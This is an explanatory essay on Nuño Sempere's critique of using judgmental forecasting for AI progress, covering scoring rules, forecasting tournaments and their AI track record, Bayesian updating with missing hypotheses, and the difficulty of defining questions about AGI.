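# Nuño Sempere on the hurdles of forecasting AI progress

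## The essay and the kind of forecasting it examines

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by weighing evidence, rather than by running a statistical model alone. Its modern form grew out of ACE, a research program that the US intelligence community started in 2010, and the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some people are reliably better at it than others. The best are called superforecasters and have high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Around 2020, funders and research groups began asking forecasters how fast artificial intelligence would improve and how dangerous it might become.

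On 7 November 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* on his blog, Measure is Unceasing. The essay lists reasons why using forecasting for this purpose is tricky, then offers three "strategies" for a reader with money to spend. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who runs the research organization Arb Research, gave early input. Sempere thinks forecasting "does OK" compared with the other ways of making sense of future AI, but that none of the options "seem great".

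*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a companion piece published a month later, is a very long list of questions about AI. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the list because it wanted better models of AI progress. According to the credits in the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Long list of AI questions*, David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Yagudin of Arb Research developed the list and Sempere completed it. In the introduction, they refer readers to a separate document on why AI may be particularly hard to forecast. That document is almost certainly the essay, since the two texts define "leading lab" in nearly the same words. Sempere now publishes his research on his own site instead of the forum.

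Sempere is himself a forecaster. He, Yagudin and Eli Lifland started the forecasting group Samotsvety by predicting as a team on a platform then known as Foretell. They took first place there in 2020 and 2021, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. From April 2020 Sempere also wrote a monthly newsletter about forecasting. He had already criticized forecasting platforms in a paper with Alex Lawsen on how their reward systems can discourage forecasters from reporting honestly.

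### How a forecasting question works

Nobody can score a hunch that AI will soon take over the translation of fiction, because "soon" has no date and "take over" has no threshold. The first step is operationalization, which means turning the vague idea into a condition that someone can check. One attempt might be the question "Before 1 January 2028, will Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette or Macmillan publish an English-language novel whose title page credits the translation to an AI system?"

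The result is a forecasting question, which needs detailed rules. For example, the rules might count an imprint as its parent company but exclude books whose title page credits a human and an AI system jointly. Such rules make the question checkable, but the question no longer fully matches the original hunch. A publisher could run every foreign novel it buys through a language model and credit nobody, and the answer would still be No.

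Forecasters then put a probability on Yes. They usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Here that might be how often large publishers have openly credited a new technology within a few years of adopting it. Forecasters adjust this figure for details specific to the case, such as translators' contracts or a recent announcement, and revise it as news arrives. The platform combines everyone's probabilities into a crowd estimate. Suppose one forecaster ends up at 70%.

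After the deadline, an administrator resolves the question, which means comparing the evidence with the written rules and officially recording Yes or No. For the translation question, this should take an afternoon, unless a title page reads "translated with the assistance of" a model. The answer then depends on the detailed wording of the rules, or on the administrator's judgment if the rules don't cover the case.

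The last step is the score. A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalizes a forecaster once the outcome is known, and the most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one of the five publishers credits an AI translator in time, the 70% forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

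A single score says little about a forecaster's skill. Events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, so a score of 0.49 may just be bad luck. Only the average over many resolved questions can separate skill from luck, so this method is hard to use on a subject where many questions take a long time to resolve.

Samotsvety lists Sempere's average score on the public site Good Judgment Open as 0.206 as of May 2023, against a median of 0.29. The site adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double what the formula above gives.

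The Brier score also rewards honesty, in a precise sense. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. If they believe 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 90% worsens it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

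The way a platform designs its contests can make its scoring improper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argued that the scoring rule Good Judgment Open used was not proper. They also pointed to tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus that paid only the top few places. Forecasters competing for those places have a reason to distort their probabilities, since a bold forecast that happens to be right can beat a field of sensible ones, and they have no reason to share useful information with rivals.

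### The efforts Sempere names

Sempere opens with four attempts to apply this kind of forecasting to AI. The earliest is the AI progress tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 on Metaculus, where anyone with an account can forecast. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. They covered economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, the number of papers in various subfields, computing hardware, and the best scores on machine learning benchmarks. Many AI questions of this type have numerical answers instead of Yes or No, so the forecaster submits a whole probability distribution. Prieto evaluated these forecasts with a log score, which is higher the more probability the forecaster placed around the true value.

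The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was more controlled. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June through October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 of them as superforecasters and 80 as experts. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change over short, medium and long horizons. The organizers explain in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions is linked to what people predict for the long term.

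The third came from Sempere's own group, Samotsvety (2022), which published AI forecasts from eleven members that September. The group gave a 32% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, where AGI means AI that changes the world about as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labor would. It gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Members' answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the method of combining them matters a lot. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). For example, forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60% combine to about 21% this way, compared with a plain average of 28%.

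INFER, short for INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk, was the one with a government audience. It was to give federal agencies forecasts about US technology competitiveness, AI in particular. INFER absorbed Foretell, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had run. Russell (2022), then chief scientist of a University of Maryland research lab, announced the move in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*. He told Maryland Today, in *Project seeks the wisdom and foresight of the crowd*, that in forecasting, "expertise is not a good predictor of being right". The program later moved to RAND, which has since ended it and keeps the site as a read-only archive.

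These kinds of forecasting are quite different, and a criticism of one may not apply to another. Sempere's worry about shallow research, for example, applies more to an open website than to his own group. Most Samotsvety members had at least read a long report by Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and the group went through it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done comparable work.

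### The argument in outline

Sempere begins with forecasters, who built their reputations on questions that resolve quickly. He doubts how far their skill carries over to questions decades out, where feedback arrives too slowly for anyone to learn from it. For example, expecting things to change less than people think helps with short-term questions but could be exactly wrong over decades.

Sempere thinks a forecast is most valuable when someone commissions it to inform a particular decision, such as whether to leave a job and found a company. He complains that, in his impression, forecasting questions about AI have mostly served a general understanding of the field instead of such decisions.

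The subject matter is another hurdle. Its concepts are hard to define precisely, and Yagudin knew of at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI" alone. The questions people care about most, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only once it is too late to act on the answer. Forecasters who like to extrapolate from history also need usable historical data. Sempere wants systematic, regularly updated series on things like the price of computation, the size of models and the funding of safety research. Some of these existed in 2023, but they were scattered.

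The most theoretical objection concerns Bayesian updating, which means revising the probabilities of a set of hypotheses according to how well each predicted the evidence. Sempere accepts this as a good model of a perfect reasoner, who has unlimited computing power and memory and whose hypotheses already include the true one, but people do not meet these conditions. He suspects that with AI in particular the correct hypothesis is likely to be missing from the set, and careful updating among the wrong hypotheses will not add it to the set.

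Sempere ends the list with forecasting as a "genre", meaning its conventions. Someone writes a question, and others research it for a fairly short time and enter a number. Platforms pay badly or not at all, so forecasting stays a hobby and good forecasters gradually leave as their careers advance. Some things worth knowing about AI never become forecasting questions.

More money could reduce the problems of thin data, low pay and sloppy question-writing, and Sempere would like someone to spend it, but it could not make a question about human disempowerment resolve early enough to be useful. His support for the objections is also uneven. He offers the point about decisions as an impression and the one about missing hypotheses as a suspicion, and the few accuracy figures for long-range forecasts appear in what he calls a "casual review". The essay is a practitioner's account of where his tools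 fall short, and it needs checking against evidence that he did not have or did not use.

Sempere does not want people to abandon forecasting tools. He compares forecasting with books, think-tank reports, online debate and deference to well-known thinkers, and finds it tolerable by comparison. He thinks it would be a mistake to switch to scenario planning because Bayesian reasoning has limits. He pitches three strategies to an imaginary billionaire, all of which keep forecasting in some form. "Accept the Faustian bargain" means trusting the long-range forecasts of whoever did best on short-range ones. "Attempt to do a Bayesianism" means writing down explicit hypotheses about AI and tracking the evidence for each. "Invest in better prediction pipelines as a whole" means funding a kind of forecasting that does not exist yet.

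Metaculus drew on the essay's companion list for a set of its own questions, as it explained in *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*. Will Aldred, who developed some of those questions while on its staff, wrote in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* that he took the essay seriously, especially its point that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. He would basically defer to the crowd on short-term geopolitics, but on certain long-term questions he wanted to see the forecasters' reasoning before giving their numbers much weight.

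## Whether short-range skill and Bayesian reasoning reach the long-range future of AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that Tetlock's teams of superforecasters in the ACE tournaments had Brier scores 15% to 30% lower (better) than prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Sempere doubts whether this skill helps predict what AI will do by 2050.

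### Why the skill might not transfer

The first premise in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* is that long-range forecasters get little feedback, which is hard to dispute. Someone who forecasts monthly events can learn from mistakes hundreds of times, while someone who forecasts 2050 gets perhaps one such lesson in a career. Forecasters can practice on past events whose outcomes they don't know, but Sempere considers this an imperfect shortcut.

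Sempere suggests more tentatively that forecasters may carry a habit of expecting little change from short-term questions over to long-term ones, without knowing where the habit came from. He adds that they learned their trade in a period of comparative technological stagnation and may have adapted to it, as startups adapted to low interest rates.

Another difficulty is that good forecasters disagree about AI risk. Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and even its least worried member gave 3%. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave 1% to human extinction from any cause by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and 0.38% to extinction from AI. A takeover need not kill everyone, but that difference probably doesn't explain a gap this large. One reader of the announcement noticed that Samotsvety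 and Metaculus, which both did very well in the blogger Scott Alexander's contest, also gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and confounded by social ties.

### The forecaster who says 2%

Sempere's last premise is that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". He imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, so one takes 50 years on average to occur. At that point, he writes, forecasters who said 2% will have a poorer track record than those who said roughly 0%.

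Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this is wrong. In a quiet year the 2% forecaster scores 0.02² = 0.0004 and the 0% forecaster scores 0. In the year of the catastrophe they score 0.98² = 0.9604 and 1. That difference of 0.0396 offsets 99 quiet years. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, for example, the totals are 0.98 and 1. The 2% forecaster wins if the first catastrophe comes before year 100, which has about an 86% chance of happening if the yearly risk is 2%. The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put 0% on something that then happens.

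Sempere's claim holds for the years before the catastrophe. After ten years, there is an 82% chance that no catastrophe has happened, in which case the forecaster who said 0% is very slightly ahead despite being wrong about the risk. A platform that picks its top forecasters during a calm decade can't detect this error.

Asking more questions would normally help show who is good at forecasting rare events. Among 500 unrelated questions with a 2% chance each, about ten events would happen, showing that anyone who said 0% throughout was wrong. But most questions about transformative AI depend on whether the same few trends continue, so if one event doesn't happen, the others probably won't either. The example should therefore have been about how little a period without rare events can teach anyone about who forecasts them well.

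### How forecasters have done on AI so far

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the Metaculus tournament had resolved unambiguously. Prieto scored the site's combined forecast as it stood when each question closed. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range would score 0. So the forecasters did better than an even spread on AI, but much worse than they did on other subjects, despite the prize money.

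Prieto found no overall lean towards fast or slow progress in the crowd's forecasts. Within individual categories, however, the crowd underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. Some of the hardware questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so they may be weak evidence about AI. He also found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years out were worse than forecasts under a year. That is a small point against Sempere, but two years is too short a range to show whether forecasts for 2050 would be reliable.

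The XPT gives a clearer comparison between kinds of forecaster. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute scored it, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Four concerned AI benchmarks or the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
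|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both expected too little AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every AI question. Both groups expected too much progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. This is what we would expect if Sempere's premise about habits is right, although the evidence comes from a single tournament. Over all 38 questions, the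 two groups were about equally accurate.

The same scoring supports his worry about predicting no change. Individual forecasters could not beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur and quantities that moved slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than most individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

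The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question in spring 2026 used the evaluator METR's measure of how long a software task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with 80% success. The best system scored 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

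Superforecasters on this panel no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. They forecast that AI would complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts forecast 2030. Over nine months, they also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

Other forecasts from the panel have been no more accurate. Todd (2026), a panelist who also underestimated AI progress, reviewed them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected less, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd argued in 2025 that AI might match humans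 in all areas by 2030, so he has a reason to favor this conclusion, but most of these numbers are easy to check. He also credits forecasters with correctly expecting AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median respondent expected AI to first solve something like a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes) in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, as late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he notes that some experts deny there is anything to explain.

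Forecasters did better in at least one case, a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the medians for three of the other four benchmarks were also fairly close. Most respondents worked on or studied AI, and many were junior. They expected the annualized revenue of three leading companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. People who follow the field closely seem able to forecast benchmarks a year ahead, at least in some years, but revenue seems harder to forecast.

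### The record over decades

Nobody has run a comparable test over decades. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts approached five years out.

Against this, Sempere cites *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. He says this "isn't terrible", but we can't judge the score without knowing how often the events happened. If a fraction b of them happened, someone who answered b to every question would score b(1 − b). For b = 50% that is 0.25, and 0.07 would be very good. For b = 10% it is 0.09, so the experts would have done only slightly better than the base rate. If b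 was below about 7.6%, they would have done worse. Slow-moving variables seldom change, so a low base rate is quite likely, but Sempere does not give one. The score should therefore carry almost no weight in either direction.

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compared forecasts over different ranges but found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion. For example, people may choose to ask easier questions when the range is long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes extending track-record methods to long horizons as an open problem.

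### The case for listening to superforecasters anyway

A defender of superforecasters can concede their poor record on AI benchmarks and still argue that AI's impact in 2050 also depends on regulation, how quickly companies adopt it, wars and economics. Nobody has a track record across all of these, and an "AI expert" may just be someone with strong opinions about one of them. The experts in the XPT were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end. So the averaged judgment of careful generalists might be the best anyone can get. Superforecasters also change their minds, as the panel results from 2026 show.

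Generalists were supposed to have the advantage in forecasting adoption, but they underestimated revenue too. Base rates don't help them either, because the disagreement is largely about which base rate applies, and being good at forecasting elections doesn't settle that. Comparing AI with previous technologies is reassuring, since none of them caused human extinction, but comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species is much less so.

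So superforecasters' views on AI probably deserve consideration, but no more weight than those of well-informed people who have followed the field. It doesn't follow that experts deserve more weight, since the researchers who gave the 2054 estimate were experts.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

If track records can't settle the question, one could fall back on the theory of Bayesian updating, which doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. After each piece of evidence, one multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

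Suppose someone has two hypotheses about AI, A and B, at 50% each, and then sees evidence that had a 1% chance under A and a 0.1% chance under B. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.005 and 0.0005, so A rises to 91%. The calculation is correct and the person now feels fairly sure of A, even though the evidence was very unlikely under A too. But A reaches 91% only because the person left out a third hypothesis, C, under which the evidence had a 30% chance. If C had started at 5%, with A and B at 47.5% each, C would have ended up at 74% and A at 23%.

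Sempere (2023), in *Just-in-time Bayesianism*, uses a coin to show how Bayesian updating can fail when every hypothesis under consideration is false. A reasoner gives 50% to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and 50% to the hypothesis that it lands heads one-third of the time. If half the tosses come up heads, the reasoner stays at 50% on each forever. To notice the problem, the reasoner has to check whether the number of heads is far from what each hypothesis predicts. The low probability of the evidence isn't enough, since any exact sequence of a hundred tosses is extremely unlikely under either hypothesis. Fifty heads in a hundred tosses is about 3.5 standard deviations from what either one predicts.

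Sempere proposes starting with a few hypotheses, searching for more when they stop predicting well, and then redoing the old calculations with the new hypotheses included. The name comes from just-in-time compilation, in which a computer translates a program into machine code only as it runs. This is a sensible description of what people do, but Sempere concedes that he has not really explained the hard part, where the new hypotheses come from and what prior they should get. The prior matters a great deal. If C had started at 1% instead of 5%, it would have finished at 36%, and someone who invents C after seeing the evidence can easily make it fit.

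The method also needs time. Sempere suggests it could cope with a previously ignored possibility, such as a world war, if its probability rises gradually before the event. It would not help with a change in AI that came with little warning.

Sempere's example of a missing hypothesis is the rise of large language models. He writes that observers in general failed to predict it, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years before these models appeared. This was a real failure, but it is not clear that a missing hypothesis caused it. The people who built the early language models evidently thought something of the sort might work, so the hypothesis was available, and others either had not heard it or gave it too little weight.

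People still disagree about what the episode refuted. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes an increasingly common view that language models turned out quite unlike what the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had led people to expect. Judging that view requires first knowing what his hypotheses predicted, as the title suggests.

The failures since then look even less like missing hypotheses. Superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance. Todd knew that progress had sped up in 2024 and might slow down again, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. These forecasters considered the right outcome but gave it too little weight, which is a more ordinary mistake than failing to think of it. Sempere may still be right about what comes next, since forecasters can't check for hypotheses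 they haven't thought of.

### Precise numbers for unprecedented events

The possibility of missing hypotheses matters to the dispute over whether figures such as "0.38%" mean anything for an event that has never happened. Suppose a careful person gives 90% to the hypotheses they can list and 10% to "something I haven't thought of". The listed hypotheses imply a 2% chance of catastrophe. The unlisted ones could imply anything from 0% to 100%, so the total chance is between 1.8% and 11.8%. Evidence for or against the listed hypotheses does little to narrow this range.

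People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that when researchers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. The reader wondered whether high estimates of AI risk were a similar artifact. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters should be less susceptible, because experts had mostly thought about the subject before and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still change an estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred.

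Careful people also disagree about other risks. XPT superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk from engineered pathogens at thirty times that from nuclear war. Such estimates are still useful for comparing views and for noticing when one has changed one's mind, but their second decimal place isn't meaningful.

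### Two of Sempere's strategies

Strategy A, the "Faustian bargain", weights people's long-range answers by their short-range accuracy, even though the skill may not transfer. Results since the essay suggest a more basic problem, that the weights may make no difference to the combined forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy in the XPT and beliefs about long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

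Counting only AI questions would favor the domain experts, who gave each of the four AI outcomes in the table between two and four times as much probability as superforecasters did. The four outcomes are not independent, since all of them depended on language models improving quickly. Treating them as a single observation would mean trusting the experts roughly three times as much as the superforecasters, while multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would mean trusting them about 65 times as much. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Equal weights give 5%, a ratio of three gives 7%, and a ratio of 65 gives almost 9%. The result depends mostly on the choice of questions and the assumption about independence, neither of which comes from anyone's track record. More XPT questions resolve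 in 2030, which will at least show whether forecasters who were accurate over two years are also accurate over eight.

Strategy B, tracking explicit hypotheses, also means turning pundits' views into probabilities and listening less to pundits whose predictions turn out wrong. Sempere hopes this would let someone see developments coming six months to two years earlier. He notes that Tetlock once received a grant to convert pundits' vague predictions into numbers, but suspects the work was never done.

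People who disagree about the long-range future of AI often make similar short-range forecasts, so short-range results do little to show who is right. The XPT participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. If one side gives an event 60% and the other gives it 50%, seeing it happen raises a neutral observer's confidence in the first side only from 50% to 55%. One reason for the agreement, according to Epoch AI, is that someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect decades to pass before machines do everything.

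Strategy B is still better than weighting people by accuracy. It requires people to say in advance what evidence would count against their views, and if results keep being unlikely under every hypothesis, that is a sign to look for a new one. Weighting people by accuracy gives no such sign, because someone always ranks first, even when everyone is wrong. But anyone who tries Strategy B should spend most of their effort finding questions where the hypotheses predict different answers, and another benchmark often won't provide one.

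## Questions that are hard to define and questions that resolve too late

Even when two hypotheses about AI predict different things, someone has to turn the difference into a forecasting question that an administrator can resolve. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes two ways to do this and presents both as unsatisfactory. The question writer can define a term such as "human-level AI" loosely and accept that forecasters will be talking about slightly different things, or put a lot of effort into making it precise.

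Suppose half the forecasters on a site take "human-level AI" to mean a system that passes university exams and give it a 90% chance, while the other half take it to mean a system that can do any office job and give it 20%. The site shows 55%, which isn't an estimate for either definition. If more people who use the second definition join next month, the figure falls even though nobody has changed their mind.

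Loose wording also makes resolution subjective. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks their own predictions for the year, including one about AI making a game from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models rated it as probably true because Steam sells visual novels advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had guided those games much more closely than the wording allowed, but also thought a good setup could probably meet the strict wording if somebody tried. The wording leaves unclear whether the question is about what AI can do or what someone has done with it.

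Sempere notes that Manifold and Polymarket, two prediction market sites, were experimenting with under-specified questions. He thinks forecasting works best with clear definitions, and that AI is "a bit of a bad fit" because those definitions are hard to produce.

### Sempere's examples

"Existential risk" can mean the risk of human extinction or of losing a large fraction of humanity's potential. A permanent world dictatorship with ten billion healthy subjects would count only under the second meaning. To use that meaning, someone would have to specify what humanity's potential was.

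More technical terms can be almost as hard to define. FLOPs per dollar, the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar buys, helps show how large a training run a given budget allows. The figure depends on the precision of the numbers, since chips typically do about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. It also depends on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Together, these two choices can change the answer for the same chip by a factor of four.

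The amount spent is no easier to define. Sempere's essay mentions Inflection, an AI company that raised money from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid them for chips and data centers. Suppose a company sells its supplier shares worth $600 million for $1 billion, then spends it all on the supplier's chips. The chips are billed at $1 billion, but the company has really given up only $600 million, so its FLOPs per dollar are two-thirds higher than they look.

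Automation is hard to measure when a new service replaces an old one instead of copying it. Sempere points out, for example, that portable music players never automated the concert hall. Similarly, a restaurant owner who wants to automate will probably change the menu and the whole experience to suit the machines. A survey of waiters might then find that they do the same tasks as before, but in fewer restaurants.

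His own definition of a "leading lab" shows what precision involves. A lab qualifies if, within the last two years, it has done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time of the run. Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁴. Lab A trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations in January and qualifies for two years. In February another company completes a run of 10²⁷, which raises the threshold to 10²⁵. Lab B trains a model identical to Lab A's in March and doesn't qualify, even though Lab A still does.

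Sempere accepts that the definition is somewhat inclusive. It is probably good enough for most purposes, but it depends on someone knowing the size of the largest run, and he warns that this information might not stay available.

### An AGI question that came down to an Atari game

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), posted to Metaculus in January 2020, tried to define its question carefully. A single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, and score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT. It also has to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play. To rule out a bundle of separate programs, the question requires that the system be able to do things like explain its SAT answers.

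In the fall of 2025, the Metaculus estimate from about 1,700 forecasters was October 2027. The following February, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick tweeted that models had met every condition except the Atari game. If he was right, the forecast had become mostly a forecast of when someone would get a general-purpose system to play the 1984 game under the question's rules and show the result, rather than of when AGI would arrive. AI companies have little commercial reason to run that test.

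Montezuma's Revenge is a reasonable criterion because it tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar skill from limited experience. Without it, the question would be even further from what most people mean by AGI. But in October 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that was AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also quotes outside researchers who doubt it. They disagreed about how general the model's abilities are, and the number of rooms it could explore in the game would not have settled that.

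Question writers can avoid such lists by letting someone else decide. The market described in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* resolves Yes if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count, so Brockman's "might" presumably wouldn't either. This is easy to resolve, but it lets companies determine the answer by what they choose to announce. The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists is less exposed to marketing, though forecasters partly have to predict what Bostrom will say.

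Metaculus also has a more demanding AGI question, with an estimate of June 2033 as of fall 2025. Under its rules, as reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Even so, traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that eventually resolves the question won't deserve to be called AGI.

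### Bundling questions into an index

Sempere's preferred remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, rather than look for one perfect question. The idea comes from *Future Indices*, a report by CSET, the Georgetown center that had run Foretell.

If forecasters put the chances that a system will meet four definitions of AGI by 2030 at 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 47.5%. That is the share of the four definitions they expect AI to meet, not the probability of AGI. If the average rises to 60% a year later, AI looks closer to AGI across the set, and an odd criterion like the Atari game has only a quarter of the weight in that average.

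The index takes more work, since somebody has to write and resolve every component question, and Sempere adds that a bundle of very similar questions can be dull to forecast. Someone also has to choose the components and their weights, and people can still disagree about those choices because they disagree about what AGI means. The method doesn't work for a concept like "disempowering humanity" if nobody can write even one good component question. An index is therefore more useful for tracking whether expectations are changing than for estimating how likely AGI is.

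### Proxies for AI progress

Benchmark scores avoid most of these arguments because they are published numbers, but AI systems quickly approach the highest score a benchmark allows. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that scores on the exam benchmark MMLU can't go much above 93% because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Long-range questions have a worse problem. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast how AI systems in 2035 will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests don't exist yet.

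METR's time horizon partly addresses this by rating easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take people. Its best-known version uses a 50% success rate, not the 80% in the expert panel's question. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this November update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

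METR can only find a model's limit if it has tasks that the model fails. In February 2026, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to do it.

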